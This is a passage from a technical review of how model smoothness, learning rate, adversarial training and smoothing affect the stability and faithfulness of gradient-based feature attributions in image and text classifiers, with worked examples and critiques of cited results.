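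The argument has two further gaps. One concerns the word "curvature". For squared loss, the quantity under the ceiling is the squared slope, and for classifiers it is the same matrix $\tilde H$ that SSR penalises. Mehrpanah and colleagues drop the second derivatives of the class scores, partly because these have little weight when the model is confident. But with two classes, the part they keep shrinks by the same factor, $1 - p$, and changes only the gradient's length, while their experiments measure only its direction. With more classes, that part can also turn the gradient by changing the mix of class gradients, so the argument still has some force, though less than it appears to.

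The other gap is that a lower ceiling does not guarantee a lower actual value. Mehrpanah and colleagues say that the distance between the two shrinks as the rate rises, but this works against their conclusion. If the ceiling falls from 10 to 2 and the distance falls from 9 to 0.5, the actual value rises from 1 to 1.5.

### Seven ways to train one network

To test the idea, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on Imagenette with learning rates of 0.005 and 0.5. They compared the effect of raising the learning rate with the effects of five other methods, all used at the lower rate. For each of 500 images, they used an attack to search for the perturbation that most changed the gradient's direction. The sensitivity score is the distance between the old and new gradients after scaling both to length 1, minus a very small penalty for changing the output.

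| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity under attack | Sensitivity to random noise | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 ± 0.54 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | None |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 ± 0.21 | 0.15 ± 0.19 | None |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.11 | None |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 ± 0.31 | 0.15 ± 0.16 | About four times slower |
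| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 0.19 ± 0.02 | A second backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 ± 0.54 | 0.15 ± 0.10 | A second backward pass |
| Ordinary, high learning rate | 83% | 0.10 ± 0.24 | 0.15 ± 0.15 | None |

The high learning rate lowered sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, a turn of about 6 degrees instead of 36, and raised accuracy by six points. Only the penalty on the input gradient gave higher accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues call this penalty "explicit curvature regularization", but it penalises slope.

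The spreads are about as large as the averages or larger. For the high learning rate, an average of 0.10 with a spread of 0.24 means the change was very uneven across images. You would get the same average and spread if 15% of the images had a sensitivity of 0.68, more than the ordinary network's average, and the rest had none. The significance tests treat the 500 images as the sample, so they give little information about how much the result would vary between training runs.

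Replacing ReLU with softplus in a finished network, without retraining, gave the lowest sensitivity but reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. The network's gradient hardly changed under attack. Normalising the gradient doesn't prevent such a misleading result, because a broken network's gradient can point in nearly the same direction everywhere. Mehrpanah and colleagues even place this network above the ordinary one in their overall ranking, which combines sensitivity, accuracy, computation and the number of settings to tune. Requiring a minimum accuracy would be a better safeguard than averaging ranks.

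The zero may also reflect a weak attack. This network's sensitivity was 0.13 under random noise, and three others, including the one with the high learning rate, also scored higher under noise than under attack. The worst-case change must be at least as large as the average random change within the same limit, so either the noise was larger than the attacks or the attacks missed much of the possible change. They could well have missed it in the ReLU networks, because Mehrpanah and colleagues, unlike Ghorbani and colleagues, do not smooth the activations during the search. Without smoothing, the search follows only the curvature of the softmax and is not directed towards the ReLU kinks. Random noise does not rely on a search, and under noise the high learning rate reduced sensitivity by about a third, from 0.23 to 0.15.

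On other datasets the gains under attack were smaller. Sensitivity fell from 0.35 to 0.24 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training did better, at 0.18. It fell from 0.27 to 0.16 for a ResNet-34 on STL10, another set of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, the high rate made integrated gradients and DeepLIFT slightly less stable. In a vision transformer on Imagenette, the gradient's sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07, but explanations based on attention often did not become more stable.

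The learning rate was what changed, so it probably caused the steadier gradients on Imagenette, but this does not show that it worked by lowering curvature. Mehrpanah and colleagues followed a small network through training, but they used the sensitivity of its attributions as a stand-in for curvature, so their results cannot show that one causes the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation tests this mechanism better because it directly seeks flat regions of the loss. It halved sensitivity on Imagenette and lowered it for the ResNet-34 on STL10, but it raised the ResNet-18's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 from 0.35 to 0.45, so flatness in the weights does not reliably produce a stable gradient.

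## Are explanations of less sensitive models more faithful?

A steadier attribution doesn't necessarily describe the model better. But limiting the model's curvature also limits the gradient's infidelity, which is its mean squared error in predicting how much the output falls when a perturbation $I$ is subtracted from the input.

### From curvature to infidelity

Taylor's theorem gives the output after the perturbation as

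$$f(x - I) = f(x) - I \cdot \nabla f(x) + \tfrac12\, I^\top H I ,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at some point on the line between $x$ and $x - I$. The gradient predicts a fall of $I \cdot \nabla f(x)$, so its error is exactly $\tfrac12 I^\top H I$. If the curvature never exceeds $K$ along the line, the error is at most $\tfrac12 K \|I\|^2$. Squaring this and averaging over perturbations gives

$$\text{infidelity of the gradient} \;\le\; \frac{K^2}{4}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|I\|^4 .$$

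Yeh and colleagues derive the same bound with a constant twice as large. The constant $1/4$ cannot be improved, because the bound is exact for $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. The curvature there is 1 and removing both features gives $\|I\|^4 = 4$, so the bound is 1, which equals the squared error of the gradient.

The bound does not depend on the model's slope. For example, the steep model $f(x) = 100\,x_1$ has zero curvature, so its gradient has zero infidelity. A limit on the slope alone guarantees much less. If the Lipschitz constant is $L$, the predicted fall and the actual fall are each at most $L\|I\|$ in size, so the error is at most $2L\|I\|$. An attribution of all zeros has an error of at most $L\|I\|$, half that bound, even though it contains no information about the model.

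A bound on curvature gives a useful limit on the gradient's prediction error for small perturbations. For example, the smoothed maximum $f_b$ with $b = 10$ has curvature of at most 5. At $(1.01, 1)$, lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.00513, while the gradient predicts 0.00525. The curvature bound limits the error to 0.00025, about 5% of the change.

Removing the whole feature is different, because the bound grows with the fourth power of the perturbation's length. The table shows what happens when $x_1$ goes from 1.01 to zero in four models that all have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

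| $b$ | Fall in output | Fall predicted by gradient | Squared error | Taylor bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.508 | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.530 | 0.21 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.738 | 0.53 | 650 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 1.010 | 1.00 | 65,000 |

Lower curvature makes the gradient more faithful here, and the slope limit can't explain this because it is the same in every row. But the Taylor bound is informative only in the first row, because from $b = 10$ on it is higher than the 4.1 that the slope limit already guarantees. In those rows, an attribution of all zeros would also be more faithful than the gradient, since the output hardly falls.

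The problem is far worse for images. Suppose a colour photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. If noise changes each value by about 1/255, a curvature of 0.86 is low enough to keep the bound at 1. If the photograph's values have a root mean square of 0.5 and the perturbation blacks it out, the curvature would have to be about 0.00005. So the bound supports using the gradient to describe the effects of small changes, but we need experiments to judge it on tests that remove features.

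In a ReLU network, the gradient predicts the change in output exactly for any perturbation that stays within one linear piece. The Taylor bound does not apply to perturbations that cross into another piece.

### When an unstable explanation must be wrong

If an attribution's predictions for two nearby inputs differ by more than the model's slope allows, the attribution must be wrong for at least one of them. Suppose we apply the same perturbation $I$ to $x$ and $x + u$, and the attribution predicts falls in the model's output that differ by $A$. If the model's slope is at most $L$, the actual falls can differ by at most $2L\|u\|$, because the original and perturbed outputs each change by at most $L\|u\|$ between the two inputs. The attribution's errors at the two inputs therefore differ by at least $A - 2L\|u\|$, so one of them must be at least half that. Yeh and colleagues prove a version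 of this that averages over perturbations.

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient predicts that lowering $x_1$ by 1 will reduce the output by 1 at $(1.01, 1)$ and by 0 at $(1, 1.01)$, so $A = 1$. The inputs are 0.014 apart, so at least one prediction must have an error of at least 0.49. The output falls by only 0.01 at the first input, an error of 0.99. The prediction for the second input is exact.

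So if a model's output changes slowly with its input, an attribution that changes abruptly between two inputs is wrong about one of them. The decision tree is not a counterexample, because its output can jump at a split, so it has no finite $L$. The argument also depends on the size of the perturbation. If $I$ is too short to reach the tie between $x_1$ and $x_2$, both gradients are exact, and $A$ is too small for the argument to imply any error.

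### What adversarial training does to infidelity

Yeh and colleagues argue that adversarial training lowers curvature and therefore infidelity. For two classes and the logistic loss, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{adversarial loss}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{ordinary loss}] + \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x)\|_* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \|H(x + \delta)\|\Big] ,$$

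where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the $\ell_1$ norm if the attack has a limit per pixel. They conclude that minimising the adversarial loss effectively minimises the two penalties on the right.

The inequality guarantees that the adversarial loss is small when the right-hand side is small, but not that the penalties are small when the adversarial loss is small. For example, changing $f(x) = x$ to $f(x) = x + 0.0001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the adversarial loss by at most 0.0001, but the curvature rises from 0 to as much as 10,000 and the gradient now varies between 0 and 2. The theorem does not rule out such ripples, though training may well avoid them.

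The measurements compare an ordinary network for handwritten digits with an adversarially trained one. They cover 50 images and use perturbations that blank out squares of up to 10 by 10 pixels. Each attribution was multiplied by the constant that gave it the lowest infidelity.

| Attribution | Infidelity, ordinary | Infidelity, adversarial | Ordinary ÷ adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 2.42 | 0.36 | 6.7 |
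| Integrated gradients | 1.78 | 0.21 | 8.5 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 0.14 | 8.6 |
| Optimised for this score | 0.46 | 0.06 | 7.7 |

Every attribution improved by nearly the same factor. The last row is the most informative because, apart from sampling error, its attribution is the best possible one for these perturbations. Its remaining infidelity comes from the part of the model's behaviour that no set of scores can predict. All four rows would look much as they do if blanking out a square moved the robust network's output about 2.8 times less than the ordinary network's. The gradient's infidelity was 5.3 times the best possible in the ordinary network and 6 times in the robust one, so the gradient did not get closer to the best available explanation.

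Dividing infidelity by the mean squared change in output would separate the two effects. Yeh and colleagues do not report that ratio, so their data show that attributions predict changes in the robust network's output with smaller absolute error, but not that they explain a larger share of those changes.

### A gradient that points to the other class

In *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) studied networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, trained with a loss from optimal transport theory. This loss gives the networks' gradients a meaning.

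Optimal transport asks for the cheapest way to move one pile of sand onto another when the cost is the distance each grain travels. In this case the piles are the images of two classes, with distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$, and a transport plan pairs each image of one class with a destination in the other. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, the lowest possible average distance equals the highest value of

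$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \nu}[f(z)]$$

that any 1-Lipschitz function $f$ can reach. Training maximises this difference and adds a penalty for images that fall on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. The sign of $f$ gives the class.

Without that penalty, it is easy to see where the gradient points. Suppose the best plan pairs $x$ with $z$. Since $f$ is 1-Lipschitz, $f(x) - f(z)$ is at most $\|x - z\|$. For the best $f$, the averages of these two quantities over all pairs are equal, so no pair can fall short. The score must then drop by exactly 1 per unit of distance all the way from $x$ to $z$. The gradient is never longer than 1, so it can produce this drop only by lying exactly along the line:

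$$z = x - t\,\nabla f(x), \qquad t = \|x - z\| .$$

Serrurier and colleagues prove that the gradient also follows the plan when the loss includes the penalty. They also show that if a gap separates the classes and the penalty's margin is small enough, $|f(x)|$ is the exact distance to the decision boundary. In that case, the nearest input with a different prediction lies along the gradient. They call a step in this direction a counterfactual explanation because it shows what would have to change for the image to belong to the other class.

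This makes the gradient faithful in a way that the Taylor bound cannot guarantee. Along the line to $z$, the score falls at a constant rate, so the gradient predicts the fall exactly, however long the step. The result does not cover steps in other directions, such as setting a patch of pixels to zero. It also describes the best possible $f$, which a trained network only approximates.

To measure faithfulness, Serrurier and colleagues replaced random sets of pixels with either random noise or zeros, then correlated the fall in the output with the total score of the replaced pixels. Uniform shrinkage cannot improve this correlation. The table gives the results for saliency maps made from the absolute value of the gradient. In the row for CelebA, a set of portraits, the network detects moustaches.

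| Dataset | Noise, ordinary | Noise, 1-Lipschitz | Zeros, ordinary | Zeros, 1-Lipschitz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.001 | 0.156 | 0.034 | 0.246 |
| CelebA | 0.052 | 0.244 | 0.082 | 0.325 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.121 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.049 | 0.147 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks did better in every row, though the gain for cats and dogs with a noise filling was small. Across the five attribution methods tested, they had the higher correlation in 35 of 40 comparisons. The exceptions include both ImageNet results for Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse map from a late layer. Their pixel rankings also changed less between nearby images on every dataset.

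The correlations are still low. At 0.24, the saliency map accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much the output falls.

Serrurier and colleagues say that on their networks the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give practically the same map, so averaging over noisy inputs is unnecessary. This claim is harder to accept, because on ImageNet the gradient scored 0.240 with a noise filling and SmoothGrad scored 0.001, and the scores of two nearly identical maps could not differ that much. The distance they measured between the two maps was also tiny for the ordinary network, so it probably reflects the scale of the maps more than their similarity.

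The comparison also changes several things at once, any of which could affect the maps. The 1-Lipschitz networks use a different loss and different activations, training keeps their weight matrices close to orthogonal, and they have no batch normalisation. They take three to six times as long to train and reached 67% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75% for the ordinary network. Doubling the number of parameters raised their accuracy to 70%.

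Their saliency maps also matched the image regions that people consider important more closely than the maps of over 100 other networks did, including one network trained specifically to match those regions. Serrurier and colleagues take this as a sign that their networks rely less on spurious patterns. But agreement with people only shows that the maps are plausible, and doesn't establish that they are faithful to how the networks make decisions.

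### Does revealing more features change the prediction?

One way to check an attribution is to show the model only the highest-scoring features and see whether it makes the same prediction. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), Xue, Alur and Wong studied what happens when some of the hidden features are then restored. If the selected features explain the prediction, revealing a few more should not change it.

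In one example, a vision transformer (an image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of patches) is 99% confident that a photograph shows a goldfish. Given only the quarter of the image that SHAP scores highest, it is still 96% confident. Revealing one more patch, out of 64 in the whole image, changes the prediction to an axolotl with 55% confidence.

Xue and colleagues call a selection stable if this cannot happen. This kind of stability concerns the prediction, not how the attribution changes between similar inputs, so it is closer to faithfulness than to what is usually called stability.

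Their guarantee needs a model that is Lipschitz in the masking of features. This means that revealing or hiding one feature changes each class probability by at most some $\lambda$. Revealing $r$ features can then lower the leading class by at most $\lambda r$ and raise the runner-up by at most $\lambda r$. So the prediction cannot change as long as

$$r < \frac{\text{gap between the two top classes}}{2\lambda} .$$

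Ordinary networks have no useful $\lambda$, so Xue and colleagues use *multiplicative smoothing* to build a model that does. The new model's output is the original network's output averaged over many random masks, which keep each feature with probability $\lambda$ and set the others to zero.

To see why it is $\lambda$-Lipschitz, suppose two selections differ in $r$ features. The network receives different inputs only if the random mask keeps at least one of those $r$ features, which happens with probability at most $\lambda r$. When it does, the network's outputs can differ by at most 1, because they are probabilities. The averages therefore differ by at most $\lambda r$.

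This argument works for any network, and the random choices for different features need not be independent. Xue and colleagues use this to avoid averaging over all $2^n$ masks of $n$ features. They give each feature a fixed position on a circle, rotate all the positions by the same random amount, and keep the features that land in an arc covering a share $\lambda$ of the circle. If there are 64 possible rotations, running the network once for each gives the exact average.

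The guarantee covers few features. The gap is at most 1, so $r$ cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1/8$, the guarantee covers at most 4 of 64 patches, and only 2 when the gap is 0.6. A smaller $\lambda$ extends the guarantee but hides more of the image. At $\lambda = 1/8$, if an explanation has 16 patches, on average only two of them stay visible to the network.

Accuracy falls for the same reason. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on masked inputs and describe the loss of accuracy as small, but it was pronounced for ResNet50. The two transformers they tested handled missing features better. The guarantees were also conservative. When they attacked the vision transformer's predictions directly, they often found that up to half of the image could be unmasked without changing the predicted class.

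The guarantee does not depend on how the features were chosen, so a random selection with the same gap as a SHAP selection gets the same guarantee. If a model predicts "goldfish" for every image, every selection gets a perfect result. The guarantee shows that the selected features are enough for the prediction, but not that the model depends on them when given the whole image.

### Counting instead of bounding

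*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue et al., 2025) replaces worst-case stability with *soft stability*, the share of ways to reveal up to $r$ more features that leave the prediction unchanged. The paper estimates this share by revealing random sets of extra features, running the model on each and counting how often the prediction stays the same. The method needs no smoothing, so the result applies to the original model.

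The number of runs does not depend on the number of features. By a standard inequality of Hoeffding, an estimate from $N$ draws lies within $\epsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2} .$$

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, 738 runs are enough.

Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability, where no set of up to $r$ extra features changes the prediction. If 299 randomly drawn sets all leave the prediction unchanged, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of all such sets would change it. So the certificate allows rare exceptions, despite the name. For example, there are 1,177 ways to reveal up to two of 48 hidden patches. If exactly one pair changes the prediction, 299 draws miss it 78% of the time. Smoothing rules out such exceptions within its radius.

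Soft stability gives useful results when many features reappear. Jin and colleagues report stability rates for up to 100 extra patches out of 196. On image classifiers, selections from LIME and SHAP had higher rates than those from gradient methods, and all of them beat random selections. So the measure depends partly on the explanation, not only on the model.

Although sampling needs no smoothing, Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often raises the rate with little loss of accuracy. With such a large $\lambda$, the earlier guarantee would cover at most one feature. Smoothing can still help because it most strongly reduces the effects that appear only when several features are visible together. The model's output can be written as a sum of terms, each of which switches on only when every feature in some set $T$ is visible. A random mask keeps the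 whole set with probability $\lambda^{|T|}$, so smoothing multiplies the term by that factor. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the effect of a single feature falls to a half, that of a pair to a quarter and that of a triple to an eighth.

For example, suppose class A leads class B by 1 when feature 1 is visible, and revealing feature 2 as well subtracts 1.5.

| Visible features | Lead of A, original | Lead of A, smoothed with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
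| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.5 | 0.125 |

Revealing feature 2 changes the prediction in the original model but not in the smoothed one, because smoothing shrinks the interaction to a quarter of its size but the lead only to half. If feature 2 had the same effect on its own, smoothing would halve both that effect and the lead, and the prediction would still change.

Jin and colleagues also prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on soft stability. In that bound, the possible damage shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$, but the distance to the decision boundary stays the same. Smoothing usually shrinks that distance too, so part of the improvement comes from a change of scale, and the faster decay of interactions is the better explanation.

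Mild smoothing helped ResNet50 and ResNet18 most. The experiments used randomly selected features, so the gain came from the model and not from a better choice of explanation.

### Is it still the same model?

Smoothing made the prediction in the last example more stable by changing it. With both features visible, the original model chooses class B and the smoothed model chooses class A, so an explanation of the smoothed model would explain a different decision.

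The same objection applies to any method that trains a less sensitive network. A hospital that wants to know why its current model flagged a patient can't learn that from an explanation of another model, even a faithful one. Serrurier and colleagues' two ImageNet networks are right on 75% and 67% of images, so they must disagree on at least 8%. Even if they agreed on every image, an explanation of one might not be faithful to the other, because models that make the same predictions can rely on different features.

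The objection doesn't apply if the less sensitive model replaces the old one, because its explanations then describe the model that makes the decisions. But those explanations may not be worth the loss of accuracy. For a model already in use, only methods that leave it unchanged can help, such as Jin and colleagues' sampling or smoothing the explanation after training.

### Gradients that the predictions do not determine

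In 2021, Srinivas and Fleuret raised a problem with the gradients of raw class scores, or logits: they can change without any change in the predicted probabilities. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to all the logits $f_1, f_2, \dots$ has no effect on the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{f_k(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} .$$

The gradient of each logit, however, changes by $\nabla g(x)$, so models that make the same predictions with the same confidence can have different saliency maps. If $g(x) = \tfrac12 c\,\|x\|^2$, every gradient changes by $c\,x$, and for a large $c$ the saliency map for every class looks like the photograph. If $g$ oscillates rapidly, every map looks like noise.

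So an attribution map of a logit, whether clean or noisy, may show little about how the model decides. It can have low infidelity, and so be faithful to the logit, while describing a part of the logit that has no influence on the prediction. The logit's slope and curvature are just as arbitrary.

The loss in adversarial training depends only on the probabilities, so $g$ does not affect it. Attacking the loss therefore does not push the model towards a smooth $g$. Weight decay and limits on each layer do restrict $g$, because the network has to compute it with the same weights as everything else.

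The remedy is to explain a quantity in which $g$ cancels, such as the difference between two logits or the logarithm of a probability. Serrurier and colleagues' two-class networks don't have this problem because the sign of their single output decides the class, so any function added to that output can change the prediction.

### Scores on inputs the model never saw

Removing features creates inputs unlike the training data, so a model may do better on removal tests only because it behaves more predictably on damaged images. The ROAD results for adversarial training are ambiguous for this reason.

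Faithfulness scores based on correlation can also favor smoother networks whose attributions are no better. Suppose an ordinary network's output on masked images is the sum of a part that reflects the removed features and an unrelated erratic part with three times the variance. Even a perfect attribution for the first part would then score only 0.5. A smoother network without the erratic part could score 1 with an attribution of the same quality.

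An attribution that misses the model's erratic behavior on images with parts removed is arguably unfaithful on those images, but few people care what a classifier does with them. The scores also depend heavily on what fills the removed parts. On ImageNet, the saliency maps of Serrurier and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz network scored 60 times as high as the ordinary network's when the filling was noise and 3 times as high when it was zeros.

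In *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, Li, He and colleagues (2023) scored random attributions on both models, a control that the ROAD comparison lacked. They trained text classifiers with a penalty on the input gradient, a form of adversarial training, and a third component that uses explanations during training. They measured sufficiency, how well the model does with only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness, how much its confidence falls without them. Higher is better for both. The table gives the results for IMDB film reviews.

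| Attribution | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, new training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, new training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The attributions became better at finding words that mattered to the model. A general change in how the model handles missing words cannot explain these gains, because the random scores barely changed. But the third component trains the model's attention to match its integrated gradients and to ignore words with low scores. This training could produce much of the improvement without making the model any less sensitive.

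## Should the explanation be smoothed when the model is not smooth?

Someone who cannot retrain a model can still smooth its explanation with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The average is usually steadier than a single gradient, but researchers disagree about whether it is less faithful. Much of the disagreement arises because SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of a function other than the model.

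### The gradient of a blurred model

Let $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature, and let

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)]$$

be the model's average output over noisy copies of $x$. This is $f$ blurred by the noise. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)],$$

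and the right-hand side is SmoothGrad. Kinks in a ReLU network do no harm here, because the noise lands exactly on one with probability zero.

For $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at noisy copies where $x_1$ is larger and $(0, 1)$ at the others. SmoothGrad is therefore $(p, 1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability that $x_1$ stays ahead:

$$p = N\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

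with $N$ the cumulative normal distribution.

| $\sigma$ | SmoothGrad at (1.01, 1) | Change when the input moves to (1, 1.01) | $f_\sigma - f$ at (1.01, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.41 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | 0.74 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 0.08 | 0.052 |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.008 | 0.56 |

At $\sigma = 0.1$ the attribution hardly changes when the two features swap places. At $(1.01, 1)$, $x_2$ gets 47% of the credit because it is the larger feature in 47% of the noisy copies. That is a fair summary of the neighbourhood but wrong as a local derivative, since a slight change in $x_2$ has no effect on the output at that point. At $(5, 1)$, where the features are far from tied, the same noise gives an attribution of $(1, 0)$.

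The blurred model's outputs can differ greatly from the original's. If the Lipschitz constant is $L$ and the input has $d$ features, the outputs of $f_\sigma$ and $f$ differ by at most $L\sigma\sqrt d$. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and $\sigma$ equal to 15% of the pixel range, this bound is $58L$. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, a typical noisy copy is about 30% as far from the photograph as an all-black image is. The classifier's training data may not have included any images like these noisy copies.

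Yeh and colleagues point out that SmoothGrad is the plain gradient of the model in use if the model's owner also averages its predictions over noisy inputs. Otherwise, SmoothGrad explains a smoothed version of the model. *NoiseGrad* (2021) proposes adding noise to the model's weights instead of the input. By the same argument, the result is the gradient of the average output of many slightly different models, so it explains an ensemble.

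### When smoothing improves both scores

Yeh and colleagues prove two theorems about smoothing any attribution $\phi$. Smoothing replaces $\phi(x)$ with a weighted average $\phi_k(x)$ of the attributions $\phi(z)$ at neighbouring inputs $z$. SmoothGrad is the case where $\phi$ is the gradient and the weights are Gaussian.

The first theorem shows that the max-sensitivity of $\phi_k$ at $x$ is at most the average max-sensitivity of $\phi$ over the neighbours. When $x$ moves, every neighbour moves with it, so the change in $\phi_k$ is the average of the changes in $\phi$ at the neighbours. The proof requires the weights to depend only on the displacement $z - x$.

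Smoothing can also make the attribution less steady at some inputs, because it spreads the gradient's jump at the tie over a wider area. Near $(1.2, 1)$ the gradient of the maximum is constant, so its max-sensitivity within a radius of 0.01 is zero. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a max-sensitivity of about 0.02 there, because some of the noisy copies cross the tie.

The second theorem concerns infidelity and needs more conditions. Write $\Delta(x) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ for the actual fall in output when the perturbation $I$ is subtracted. Let $e(z) = I \cdot \phi(z) - \Delta(x)$ be the error made by using a neighbour's attribution to predict the fall at $x$. Then define

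$$C_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(z) - \Delta(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}[e(z)^2]}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\big[(\mathbb{E}_z\, e(z))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}[e(z)^2]} .$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's behaviour varies little between neighbours compared with the errors. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if some neighbours predict too much and others too little, so that their errors cancel. The theorem says that

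$$\text{infidelity of } \phi_k \text{ at } x \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average infidelity of } \phi \text{ over the neighbours}.$$

Smoothing is therefore guaranteed to do no worse than the neighbourhood average if $C_2 \le 1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}$. Yeh and colleagues allow $C_1$ to be as high as $1/\sqrt2$, but the denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below $1/4$. They also take the largest $C_1$ and $C_2$ over all inputs, but their proof works for each input separately, and the theorem is more useful that way.

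Suppose we lower $x_1$ by 1 in the maximum example, with $\sigma = 0.1$.

| Input | Actual fall | Gradient's squared error | SmoothGrad's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.01, 1) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1.01) | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |

At the first input, $C_1$ is 0.02, $C_2$ is 0.52, and the neighbours' average infidelity is 0.42. This gives a bound of 0.30, quite close to the actual 0.27. At the second input, the gradient was exactly right, and smoothing made the explanation worse. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares SmoothGrad's infidelity with the neighbours' average. Yeh and colleagues say this average is usually very close to the infidelity at the input itself, but the two differ greatly near a kink.

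Their experiments showed no trade-off at moderate noise levels. They averaged each attribution over 200 copies of the image, with every pixel value changed at random by up to 0.2, and reported means over 50 images per dataset.

| Data and attribution | Max-sensitivity, original | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, original | Infidelity, smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
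| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

In these experiments, smoothing worsened neither max-sensitivity nor infidelity for any of the attributions tested. Smaller attributions can't explain this, because each attribution was scaled to length 1 before max-sensitivity was measured and given its best scale before infidelity was measured. But infidelity fell by a large amount only on MNIST, where the perturbation in this comparison replaced the whole digit with a noisy black image. As the smoothing noise on MNIST increased from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose.

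Yeh and colleagues also give an example in which very wide smoothing works well. Their function is a staircase that never differs from the average of its two features by more than 0.5. At $(20, 11.9)$ its value is 16 and its gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the second feature seems irrelevant. But raising the second feature to 15.9 raises the output to 18. SmoothGrad with very wide noise gives about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which predicts that rise correctly. Smoothing works better here than for the maximum because the function is linear apart from its small steps.

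### Free for a robust model, at a price for others?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that the answer depends on the model. They prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model's explanations are already robust without smoothing. They also prove that combining a non-robust model with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations. They argue that this may make the explanations less faithful, and prove that the trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. They tested their claims on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

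The first claim depends on what "robust" means. Limiting the model's slope is enough to keep SHAP and SmoothGrad explanations stable, but a stable gradient requires low curvature.

The second claim also needs a condition, because smoothing does not improve the explanation for every model. For $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, averaging the gradient over noise leaves it at $(x_2, x_1)$, so SmoothGrad is exactly as stable and faithful as the gradient. The same holds for every linear or quadratic function, so SmoothGrad can be "strictly more robust" only for other models.

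A later revision of *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites Tan and Tian for an "inevitable trade-off" between faithfulness and stability. Tan and Tian claim only that faithfulness may fall, and the quadratic example shows that the trade-off is not inevitable. Yeh and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Tan and Tian's claim, since it guarantees an improvement only when its conditions hold.

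Some of Yeh and colleagues' measurements support the idea that robust models have less need of smoothing. Smoothing lowered the infidelity of gradient times input from 2.42 to 1.88 in an ordinary network for handwritten digits, but only from 0.36 to 0.35 in an adversarially trained one. Smoothing still lowered the robust network's max-sensitivity, from 0.21 to 0.13. Training a robust model also has drawbacks, which may include lower accuracy.

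### Distance from the original gradient

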